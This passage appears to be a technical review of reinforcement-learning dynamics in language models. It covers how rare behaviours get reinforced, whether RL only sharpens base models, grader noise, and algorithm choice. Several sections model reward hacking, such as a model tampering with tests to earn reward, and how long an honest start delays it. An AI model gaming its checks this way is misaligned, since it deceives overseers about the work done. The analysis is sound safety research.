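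Chance matters most on hard prompts. Suppose A and B each start at 0.5% and the model fails 99% of the time. Most groups of eight contain no success and change nothing. A group that does contain a success usually has only one. If that success uses A, an update with a learning rate of 1 makes A about 1.13 times as likely as B. If all later updates were average, A would reach 86% and B 13% by the time the failure rate fell to 1%. In a real run, later successes would also add noise, but each early one would have a similar effect.

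These calculations treat one prompt at a time, which probably overstates the role of chance in broad habits. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* trained its language models on 64 prompts per update, with eight attempts at each. If a habit were equally common on all the prompts and the network learned it as a single preference, each update would draw on 512 attempts, and the noise would be about eight times smaller than with one group. A preference between two proofs of one theorem gets no such averaging. How much averaging a real habit gets depends on how much its parameters overlap across prompts, which the bandit model leaves out.

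Geodesic lists as open questions how much outcomes vary across language-model runs and how that variation depends on the first few updates. It also asks whether developers could "rejection sample" early steps, discarding unlucky ones so that a run starts on a better path. The toy model suggests they would need to watch dozens of updates rather than one. They would also need another way to distinguish the two behaviours, because the reward does not differ between them.

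## When a behaviour is too rare to be reinforced

Chance can determine which of two behaviours is reinforced only if the model sometimes produces both. On a hard prompt, most groups of sampled responses may contain no successes at all, which leaves training with nothing to reinforce in those groups.

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt shows a behaviour and earns the reward. A group of G attempts contains at least one such success with probability

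1 − (1 − p)^G

When successes are rare, the chance that a group of G samples contains at least one success is roughly G times *p*, where *p* is the chance that a single sample succeeds. If *p* is one in a thousand and each group has eight samples, about one group in 125 contains a success.

If nothing else earns a reward on that prompt, the model learns nothing from the other 124 groups, because every advantage in them is zero, whether the answer is nearly correct or gibberish. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call these zero-advantage groups and point out that they come mostly from the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn. If training includes a KL penalty, a group in which every answer fails can still move the policy, but only back towards the reference.

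A group of attempts is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance of this as 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the model's success rate and G is the group size. For groups of eight, *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives a chance of 99.2% when the model succeeds half the time and 33.7% when it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time. If GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a group with one success has the same total squared advantage as an evenly split group, so difficulty mainly affects how often a useful group appears.

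### Slow at both ends

The same pattern appears in the averaged equations, which leave out the effects of sampling. For one correct and one incorrect mode, Rad and colleagues show that GRPO with a perfect grader reduces the failure rate e at a speed proportional to [e(1 − e)]^(3/2). Learning is fastest at a success rate of 50% and about 127 times slower at 1% or 99%. Without GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, the exponent is 2 and learning at 1% is about 640 times slower than at 50%.

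When the exponent is 2, a rare behaviour's probability grows at a rate proportional to its square. The growth is slow for a long time and then abrupt. If the abrupt rise comes at time T, the probability has only doubled by T/2 and is ten times its starting value at 0.9T. T is inversely proportional to the starting probability, so a behaviour that starts ten times rarer takes ten times as long. Someone who stopped the run at T/2 would probably conclude that the model couldn't learn the behaviour.

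Dividing by the spread helps a rare behaviour most when groups are large enough to contain some successes. Rad and colleagues' averaged equation assumes they are, and in it a behaviour that starts a hundred times rarer takes only ten times as long to reach 50%. When most groups have no successes, a lone success in a group of G attempts can have an advantage of at most the square root of G − 1, and a behaviour a hundred times rarer takes about a hundred times as long, as it would without the division. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) leaves out the division because dividing inflates the advantage of rare successes and can make training unstable. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of that paper's hard problems within 16 attempts, leaving a large "dead zone" of problems that gave almost no signal.

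An earlier proof, in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), covers a much wider class of models and rewards. It shows that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the output's length and on how sensitive the network is to its parameters. The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so a model that gives uniformly poor answers to a prompt gets as little gradient from it as one that gives uniformly excellent answers. Drawing more samples can't remove the bound, because it applies to the exact gradient.

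Razin and colleagues then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts with low rewards that barely varied. On one of them, NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 under RL and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate or adding randomness did not fix the problem. A short warm start was the most promising remedy they tried.

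### The key and the hammer

These results concern prompts on which the model almost always fails. A useful behaviour can also be rare in a model that usually succeeds some other way. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They built a puzzle world in which they could calculate the best decision exactly, and used language models small enough to train from scratch.

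In each game, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie next to each obstacle. A locked chest might come with a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always works. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

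If 5% of locks have changed, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a changed lock at 21% after the key fails once, 57% after it fails twice and 87% after it fails three times. If the player has one try left after two failures, the hammer wins 57% of the time. The key wins only if the lock is normal and the key works, which has a probability of 43% times 80%, or about 35%. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

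Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained each model on 9 million games played by a scripted player who hedged instead, switching to the hammer with a probability equal to the current chance that the lock had changed. The models, most of which had 10.7 million parameters, learned to hedge too. They put 22% of their bet on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two.

The RL algorithm was GRPO without a KL penalty or division by the rewards' standard deviation, and the reward was 1 for leaving the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise. Training made the models decisive, with a 10% probability of choosing the hammer after one failure and 77% after two. For locks that changed 30% of the time, switching was already the better choice after one failure, and there the hammer's probability rose from 67% to 84%. RL did not simply strengthen the most familiar action, even though the models won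 most of the rewarded games with the key.

They then made the switch to the hammer after two failures rare. In most of the games in the new training data, a second scripted player kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to help in the RL games. Depending on the mixture, the switch after two failures appeared from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. The rewards were unchanged, so the hammer was still the better choice after two failures.

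Of the 210 RL runs across these mixtures, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine tested rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some. A rule pairs an obstacle with its usual tool, such as the chest with the key. Where the data showed the switch most often, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch on most rules, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues call taking off. Where the data showed it in at most one decision in 232, none of the 90 runs took off, and RL reduced the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half.

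In the runs that took off, the model seems to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A likely explanation is that all the rules share one mechanism, so a success on any rule strengthens switching on every rule. The team has not tested this by looking inside the models. The bandit cannot represent this transfer because its logits are independent, but its slow start and abrupt rise resemble the all-or-nothing results.

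### A count that predicts take-off

Two runs with the same settings could still end differently. The best predictor of the outcome was the number of groups expected to include at least one attempt that switched and won, based on the starting policy before any training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the chance for each group as 1 − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single attempt switches and wins and G is the number of attempts in the group, then added up these chances over the run. In 400 runs, about 10 expected successful groups gave a 10% chance of taking off, about 35 gave 50%, and about 80 gave 90%.

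How a run divides its attempts into groups can therefore matter a lot. Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts, the number in their standard recipe. The new action can win on 2% of the problems, and each attempt at those problems has a 5% chance of using it and winning. The values in the last column come from the curve they fitted to their runs.

| Attempts per group | Groups in the run | Groups on winnable problems | Chance of a win in each of those | Expected successful groups | Predicted chance of take-off |
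|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 512 | 18.5% | 95 | 95% |
| 64 | 1,600 | 32 | 96.2% | 31 | 43% |
| 256 | 400 | 8 | nearly 100% | 8 | 7% |

All three runs would produce about 102 winning attempts. Large groups waste many of them because a dozen wins fall on one problem and none on most others. If every problem instead had a 0.1% chance of a win per attempt, group size would hardly matter. Groups of 4 would give 102 successful groups, and groups of 256 would give 90.

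The experiments showed a similar pattern. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. When the large-group runs went through the same 400 problems eight times, all 10 took off. This used eight times as many attempts but added no new problems, so a prediction based on the number of distinct problems would have been less than one success.

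It is less clear why the number of groups with a win should matter more than the number of winning attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues argue that a second win in a group adds little because the group's update already points towards the hammer. But with undivided advantages, 13 wins in a group of 256 produce about twelve times the total push of one win, so the basic policy gradient would suggest counting winning attempts. Counting groups still predicted the outcomes better when the team changed the optimiser or removed the limit on gradient size, so the rule rests on experiments rather than a derivation.

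More training made some apparently impossible switches learnable. When the starting policy switched at one decision in 232, no run learned to switch on the standard training budget. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs did, close to the predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the same calculation implies that a 50% chance of learning it would take about 40 times the standard budget. The same reasoning should apply to behaviour the developer doesn't want, so a long run may reinforce a way of cheating that is too rare for a short run to reinforce.

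The count can also underestimate a run's chances, because it uses only the starting policy, and practice on a problem makes a win on the next visit more likely. With the total number of groups held fixed, the share of runs that took off rose from 6 of 10 when the model saw each problem once to 10 of 10 when it saw each one 32 times, while the count predicted about 6 throughout. Restarting loses the progress made through practice. When one budget was divided among eight fresh starts, only 3 of 10 seeds took off in any of them, compared with 9 of 10 for a single long run.

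Across 910 runs under thirteen training recipes, counting successful groups always predicted take-off better than counting attempts or distinct problems. However, the threshold was two to three times higher with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser, and about one and a half times as high with a strong KL penalty or division by the spread. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters. The fitted curve did not reliably predict results for recipes outside the range it was fitted to, so the threshold of 35 successful groups can't be assumed to hold for other models.

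### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

Researchers disagree about a similar question in larger language models, which is whether RL teaches new abilities or just makes the model use existing ones more reliably. The second is often called sharpening. The usual evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For a single prompt this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for a group, so a starting model's pass@8 on a prompt is also the chance that its first group of eight contains a success.

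In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when given many attempts.

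With so many attempts, a model might guess the right numerical answer without solving the problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it could solve, those it got right in less than 5% of attempts. The base model produced at least one valid solution on 24 of 25, and the trained model on 23 of 25. Coding tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing, showed the same crossover. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two competition problems.

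The result has held up in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off on tasks that require a model to use tools over several turns, where the researchers had expected later training to matter more. They gave the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model 128 attempts at each task in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model always solved from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share it never solved from 12.4% to 44%.

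Their "sharpening tax" compares how much two models gain from extra attempts. Each model's score is the average gap between its pass@K at the largest budget and its pass@k at smaller ones, divided by its single-attempt failure rate. The tax is the base model's score minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. A positive tax doesn't always mean a loss of ability. A model that solves 90% of tasks on its first attempt and gains nothing from more attempts would have a positive tax against a base model that needs 128 attempts to reach 90%. Oh and colleagues also compared released models whose training recipes are not fully public, so RL may not have caused all of the change.

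RL does more than make a model's most likely answers more likely, although the term "sharpening" can also suggest that this is all it does. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a sampling method that favours whole answers to which the model already assigns high probability. On a 4-billion-parameter base model, it brought no consistent gain on competition problems. The paper then used the base model to generate answers, but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. The combination solved 67.5% of problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the RL-trained model. RL had changed a small number of important choices, and much of the variety it removed was in other choices.

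*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* provides the main contrary evidence, from partly pretrained models. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised a 1-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, and also raised pass@32 substantially. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The paper suggests that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning, leaving RL to refine them.

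Prior fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments and still saw the base models overtake the RL-trained ones. Another difference is that *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* stopped at 32 attempts, while some of the crossovers Yue and colleagues found came only after hundreds.

### A threshold set by the sampling budget

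Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer because it depends on what the model can do before RL. Qu distinguishes whether the model can carry out each step of a solution from whether it ever produces a complete solution within the available number of attempts. The second depends on the number of attempts as well as the model, and no finite number of failures can show that success has probability zero.

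Qu tested this on a small task with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after nine. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including at least one of each. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B after it had learned each operation separately and seen different numbers of worked examples combining the two. Figures after RL are averages over three runs.

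| Worked combinations seen | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

With no examples, the model learned nothing from RL, even though it could do every step perfectly. With 100 examples, RL greatly expanded the set of problems it could solve in 64 attempts. With 300, RL had little room to expand that set and mostly improved reliability. The same algorithm on the same task therefore produced failure, expansion or something close to sharpening, depending on the starting policy.

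RL can work even when the starting model succeeds very rarely. Gemma-3-1B, with no worked combinations, also failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems, yet RL raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu later found that before RL the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each, which could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. The test set of 150 problems was too small to reveal successes this rare.

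A threshold on the number of successes sampled during training could reconcile much of this evidence. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. Its pass@256 is 92%, so by Yue and colleagues' measure the model is well able to solve the problem. But if training samples the problem in ten groups of eight, there is a 45% chance that all 80 attempts will fail. RL may barely improve the model on such problems while making it reliable on easier ones, which looks like sharpening.

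Suppose a skill succeeds once in 20,000 attempts, which corresponds to a pass@256 of about 1%. A run that makes a million attempts at problems requiring the skill would produce about 50 successes on average. If those successes strengthen one shared skill, as in the puzzle world, they might be enough for its success rate to climb rapidly. Pass@256 could then rise from 1% to nearly 100%, which most people would call a new ability. If each problem instead needed its own trick, reinforcing a success on one problem would not help with the others, and the same number of attempts might achieve very little.

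The early-checkpoint results fit this account. A model with 2% accuracy has plenty of room to improve at 32 attempts, and if its successes were spread evenly over the prompts, nearly half of the groups of 32 used in that study would contain one. When successes are barely common enough to learn from, luck should matter more. At 4 billion tokens, some random seeds learned and others didn't, but this difference had disappeared by 10 billion. The same study found that groups of 5 gave more improvement than groups of 64 for the same computation, especially on hard questions, as we would expect from counting the groups that contain a success.

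If RL fails because successes are missing, supplying a few should help. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned models on a handful of teacher-written solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then applied RL, and repeated the cycle three times. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

A threshold explains why RL fails to improve performance on some problems, but not why pass@256 falls. In the bandit model with exact gradients, the success rate on every trained prompt rises, so pass@k can't fall for any *k*. But Yue and colleagues saw it fall even on the training problems, so the decline must come from something the simple model leaves out, such as sampling noise or updates on one prompt that make rare solutions to another less likely. The puzzle runs that failed to improve are a small-scale example, because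 RL reduced the hammer's already low probability.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to test their count on a larger model, OLMo-3-7B, whose behaviours came from ordinary pretraining. Its final version won only 60% of the normal games, mostly because it replied with invalid actions, so they could not run RL on it.

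## How long a good start holds off a better-paid behaviour

An early lead can protect an honest method from a dishonest one that earns the same reward, but cheating often earns more. Geodesic's post models this case with an AI system that can honestly complete only 80% of its tasks. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average. The system can also engage in *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the tests. The hack always works and earns 1.

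Under full-gradient dynamics, hacking always takes over eventually, because Barzdukas and colleagues' proposition implies that a lower-reward behaviour cannot keep a lasting share of the policy's probability. The starting policy can still determine how long this takes, from a few hundred updates to far more than any real run would make.

### When honesty gains on hacking

Write h for the probability of an honest attempt, k for a hack and V for the average reward. Each logit moves at a rate equal to its behaviour's probability times its advantage, so the logarithm of h/k changes at the rate h(0.8 − V) − k(1 − V). While V is below 0.8, honesty gains on hacking if

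h/k > (1 − V)/(0.8 − V)

When the model almost always fails, V is near zero and honesty needs to be 1.25 times as likely as hacking. The required ratio rises to 1.5 when V is 0.4 and to 5 when V is 0.75. Above 0.8, no lead is large enough, because honest attempts then earn less than the average. Training raises V, so an early lead has to keep growing to remain sufficient.

If a policy starts with 90% failure, 6% honesty and 4% hacking, the ratio of honesty to hacking is 1.5. That is above the required 1.28, so honesty gains at first. With the same failure rate but 5.5% honesty and 4.5% hacking, the ratio is only 1.22, and honesty loses ground from the first update.

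We can follow the rest of each path with the reciprocal exponentials exp(−z) used earlier. Each changes at the rate −(r − V)/Z, where r is the behaviour's reward and Z is the softmax total. If we add the one for failure to four times the one for hacking and subtract five times the one for honesty, the r and V terms cancel, so this combination stays constant. The sum of the logits is also constant, and these two constants determine the path.

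In the run that starts with 6% honesty and 4% hacking, the ratio of honesty to hacking rises from 1.5 to a peak of about 1.69 when the failure rate has fallen to about 41%. The ratio then declines until the two behaviours are equally common, at 45% each, while the model still fails 9% of the time. Honesty stays ahead for much longer in runs that favour it more strongly at the start.

| Honest at start | Hacking at start | Highest honest share | Training time until hacking draws level |
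|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 4.5% | 35% | 12 |
| 6% | 4% | 49% | 21 |
| 7% | 3% | 82% | 62 |
| 8% | 2% | 96% | 250 |
| 9% | 1% | 99.5% | about 1,800 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the last run needs about 18,000 updates. At time 600, a third of the way through, 99.5% of its attempts are honest and 0.3% are hacks. Someone who stopped training there would reasonably conclude that it had made the model honest.

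Honesty stays more common than hacking for so long partly because the model still fails occasionally. When nearly all attempts are honest, the condition above simplifies, and honesty becomes more likely relative to hacking only while failures are more than half as common as hacks. Failures keep the average reward below 0.8, which gives honest attempts a positive advantage. This advantage shrinks as the model fails less often. Mei and Osband describe the general mechanism, in which actions worse than the dominant one lower the average reward and so reinforce the dominant one.

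### A policy that is almost wholly honest

Now suppose the model no longer fails at all. A share e of its attempts are hacks and the rest are honest, so V is 0.8 + 0.2e. A hack has an advantage of 0.2(1 − e) and an honest attempt has one of −0.2e. Multiplying by the probabilities, the hack's logit rises at the rate 0.2e(1 − e) and the honest logit falls at the same rate. The log-ratio therefore moves towards hacking at twice that rate, and the share of hacks grows as

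de/dt = 0.4 e²(1 − e)²

Integrating gives the time for hacks to reach half of all attempts:

T = 2.5 [1/e − 1/(1 − e) + 2 ln((1 − e)/e)]

T is about 270 when hacks start at a 1% share and about 2,530 when they start at 0.1%. The first term dominates when hacks are rare, so T grows roughly tenfold when they are ten times rarer. Making them rarer doesn't change the outcome unless their probability is exactly zero.

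Most of this time passes with little visible change. Starting from 1%, hacks take 237 units of training time to reach 10%, then only 33 more to reach 50% and another 33 to reach 90%. At a learning rate of 0.1, that means over 2,300 updates to reach 10% and about 660 more to reach 90%. Even so, with groups of eight, training would sample around 500 hacks before their share passed 10%, which gives a developer who can recognise a hack many chances to catch one.

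Better honest performance can delay hacking as effectively as a starting policy that hacks less, because it narrows the gap between the two rewards. For a gap of d, the coefficient 0.4 becomes 2d. If the model could honestly complete 90% of the tasks instead of 80%, the gap would halve and hacking would take twice as long to catch up. At 99%, it would take twenty times as long as at 80%.

All of this assumes that the model makes a single choice between honesty and hacking that applies to every task. If it could learn a separate preference for each task, hacking would spread faster, but only on tasks the model couldn't do honestly. On the 80% of tasks it can complete, honesty and hacking both earn 1, so training would favour neither. On the other 20%, honest attempts earn nothing and hacks earn 1, so hacks would go from 1% to 50% of attempts in only 54 units of training time. A real network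 shares some of what it learns across tasks, so it would presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Starts that look safe on average

Geodesic simulated the model in five full-gradient runs that started with the same failure rate but different splits between honesty and hacking. With an even split, the policy moved towards hacking. When hacking started out rare enough, the policy first learned to complete tasks honestly. But along the base of the triangle, where the model no longer fails, the arrows all point towards hacking. In Geodesic's interactive version of the simulation, a policy that starts out favouring honesty approaches the honest corner, then turns sharply towards hacking as the number of updates increases.

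Geodesic then ran the same model from four starting policies, with random sampling, small groups and a high learning rate. Runs from some of these starts ended in a wide range of policies. Some sampled runs drew hacks early by chance and learned to hack, even from starts where the full-gradient path was still honest at the end of the run. Geodesic concludes that a developer who wants high confidence in an honest result needs a more favourable start than the average path suggests.

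If the policy starts at 6% honesty and 4% hacking, two unlucky groups are enough to make the average update favour hacking. Under RLOO with groups of eight and a learning rate of 1, a lone success again shifts the ratio of honesty to hacking by a factor of about 1.13, so a group with one hack and seven failures lowers it from 1.5 to 1.32. That is still just enough for honesty to gain. A second such group lowers the ratio to 1.17, well below the 1.3 now required. The first two rewarded attempts will both be hacks in about one run in six.

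### The same delay as a defect

Most of the theory on this subject comes from researchers who assume that the reward measures what the designer wants, so they see a policy that lingers near the second-best action as stuck. Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, call the unavoidable sensitivity to starting parameters a "softmax gravity well". They want to escape this sensitivity, but in Geodesic's example it is the only thing holding off the hack.

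*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives the clearest illustration, using exact gradients and three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The actions could stand for a hack, honest work and a poor attempt. With starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, it moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

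The paper also gives a threshold beyond which the best action's probability no longer falls. If the rewards in descending order are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the threshold for the ratio of the best action's probability to the worst action's is (r₂ − r₃)/(2(r₁ − r₂)). For Geodesic's rewards this is 0.8/0.4, or 2, which matches the earlier finding that honesty near its corner needs failures to be more than half as common as hacks. A smaller difference between the top two rewards raises the threshold, so the best action can decline for longer.

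The same paper proves that the expected reward always approaches the maximum. At its chosen learning rate of 0.4, the shortfall after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has during the run. With c at 1%, this bound guarantees only that hacking will reach half of all attempts within 500,000 updates, whereas the equation for an almost wholly honest policy predicts that this will take about 680.

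For a single choice, a delay of roughly 2.5/e is consistent with the finding in some papers that softmax policy gradient can take exponential time to escape, because a probability is exponential in a logit. Each extra unit of lead in the honest logit makes the hack about 2.7 times rarer and the delay about 2.7 times longer.

Learning can take far longer when it involves a sequence of decisions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a chain of situations with at most three actions in each in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. The policy begins with every action equally likely, and training uses exact gradients. The time needed to learn the right action in one situation is at least on the order of the time needed two steps earlier in the chain, raised to the power 1.5. If one situation takes 1,000 updates, the situation two steps later takes about 32,000,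 the one two steps after that takes nearly 6 million, and the one another two steps later takes more than 10 billion, ignoring constants. The chain shows that a uniform start doesn't guarantee fast learning when later choices depend on earlier ones. But Li and colleagues designed it to be difficult, so it doesn't tell us how long a coding agent would take to discover a multi-step hack.

These times all belong to the plain softmax gradient, and other algorithms or a KL penalty can change them greatly.

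### Early commitment to a worse action

With random sampling, a run can also come to favour a worse action by chance and then face the slow escape just described. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a case with many bad actions and two good ones, one slightly better than the other, where the good actions have noisy rewards. The bad actions quickly lose probability to the good ones. But unless the learning rate is very small, one good action, determined by chance, has nearly all the probability by the time the bad actions have almost none, and it may be the worse of the two.

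Lattimore proves that to avoid this, the learning rate must be at most on the order of the squared difference between the two best rewards. If honest work earned 0.99 and a hack earned 1, the squared difference would be 0.0001. With only two actions, a learning rate slightly below the difference itself would be enough. Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) extends the positive result to ordinary discrete updates, under a similar limit on the learning rate that Lattimore calls "disappointing".

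The proof that larger learning rates fail assumes that the number of actions grows with the logarithm of the run's length, and Lattimore doubts that three actions would be enough. The proof therefore doesn't explain the spread in Geodesic's three-behaviour runs, which were also short. A language model has many more ways to fail than Geodesic's model, so in that respect it is closer to Lattimore's case. But Lattimore's algorithm uses raw rewards from single attempts, without a group average to reduce the noise.

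Such an early commitment is not permanent. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the sampled softmax gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves the same for a continuous-time version. It also bounds the total reward lost along the way, at learning rates much higher than Lattimore's limit. This is compatible with Lattimore's result because part of the bound grows exponentially with the number of actions, so in his example it can allow a wait longer than the whole run.

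The escape is possible because, under the plain gradient, the policy never stops trying any action. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that sampled updates cannot make an action's probability fall faster than about 1/t after t updates. The expected number of times the policy tries the action therefore grows at least about as fast as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which has no upper limit.

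Some faster methods lose this property. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) analyses natural policy gradient, which rescales updates so that a rare action's logit can change as fast as a common one's. The method approaches the best action exponentially fast with exact gradients, but with sampled rewards and no baseline it can settle permanently on any action, even the worst. Each time the policy samples an action, that action's logit rises by its reward divided by its probability. If the early samples all happen to be honest, the probability of a hack shrinks exponentially, so the expected number of future hacks is finite and there is a real chance that the policy never tries one.

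Mei and colleagues prove that this is a general trade-off. An algorithm that learns only from its own samples, with no outside information about which action is best, either converges no faster than 1/t or has some chance of never reaching the highest-reward action. That chance is a drawback when the reward is correct. If the highest-reward action is a hack, it means the policy might settle permanently on honest behaviour, though it could equally well settle on the hack.

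A good starting policy is better protected than theorems about infinite training suggest, because real training runs are finite. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being a hack and training makes 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is a hack.

### When the grader is worse than chance

A hack is a flaw in the grader that the model can exploit. Graders also make ordinary mistakes, and Rad and colleagues asked how many of these RL can tolerate. They summarise a grader by J, the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate has a J of 0.

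For one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, let w be the probability of a wrong answer. Under GRPO it changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the sign. While J is positive, wrong answers disappear, and mistakes by the grader affect only how quickly. At J = 0 the average update is zero. Below zero, training eliminates the correct answers instead. Rad and colleagues describe this as a difference between the "rate" of learning and its "fate".

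A grader that passes 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. When half the answers are wrong, the model improves about half as fast with this grader as with a perfect one. The share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² if the grader never rejects a correct answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained the language model Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code and added random errors to the grading. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, with a sharp change at zero. The runs lasted two passes through the training data, long enough to show the direction of learning but not whether noisy grading would eventually produce the same accuracy as clean grading.

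J can also change during training even if the grader doesn't. If we count Geodesic's honest attempts as correct and all others as wrong, the grader passes 80% of the correct attempts, and among the wrong ones it passes every hack and no failure. In the run that starts at 6% honest and 4% hacking, hacks are initially about 4% of the wrong attempts, so J starts at about 0.76. As training removes failures, hacks become a larger share of the wrong attempts, and J falls. It reaches zero when hacks make up 80% of the wrong attempts. At that point the average reward is 0.8, and honest attempts start to lose share to hacks.

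A high J before training therefore gives only limited reassurance. Suppose a grader passes 80% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so J is 0.75. If it passes wrong answers at random, J stays there and training favours correct answers. If the 5% all come from one trick that always works, J starts at the same value, but the trick gets an average reward of 1 while correct answers get 0.8. To distinguish these cases, a developer would have to check whether the grader passes any kind of wrong answer more often than it passes correct ones, including kinds the starting policy rarely produces.

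## How the choice of algorithm changes the effect

Under the plain softmax gradient, each logit moves at a rate proportional to the behaviour's own probability. This factor widens the gap between equally rewarded behaviours and makes a rare hack slow to take over. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* lists as an open question how far its conclusions hold under a different parameterisation. Changing the algorithm can matter as much as changing the parameterisation. Some algorithms cancel the probability factor, so a favourable start delays a hack much less. Others penalise leaving the starting policy, which can hold off a hack indefinitely if the penalty is strong enough.

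### Replicator dynamics

Raising a logit by 1 hardly changes the policy if the behaviour has a probability of one in a million, but changes it a great deal if the probability is 50%. The *natural gradient* accounts for this by measuring a step's size as how much it changes the probabilities. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the policy is to each logit.

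For a softmax policy, this matrix has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Multiplying it by the list of rewards gives pᵢ(rᵢ − V), which is exactly the ordinary gradient. Undoing the multiplication therefore gives back the rewards, apart from a constant added to every logit, which has no effect. Each logit now moves at the rate rᵢ − V, without the factor pᵢ, and the probabilities follow

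dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − V)

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, which describes how a type spreads through a population when it does better than average. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that the natural gradient turns their dynamics into this equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had already made this connection for policies whose logits come from a neural network.

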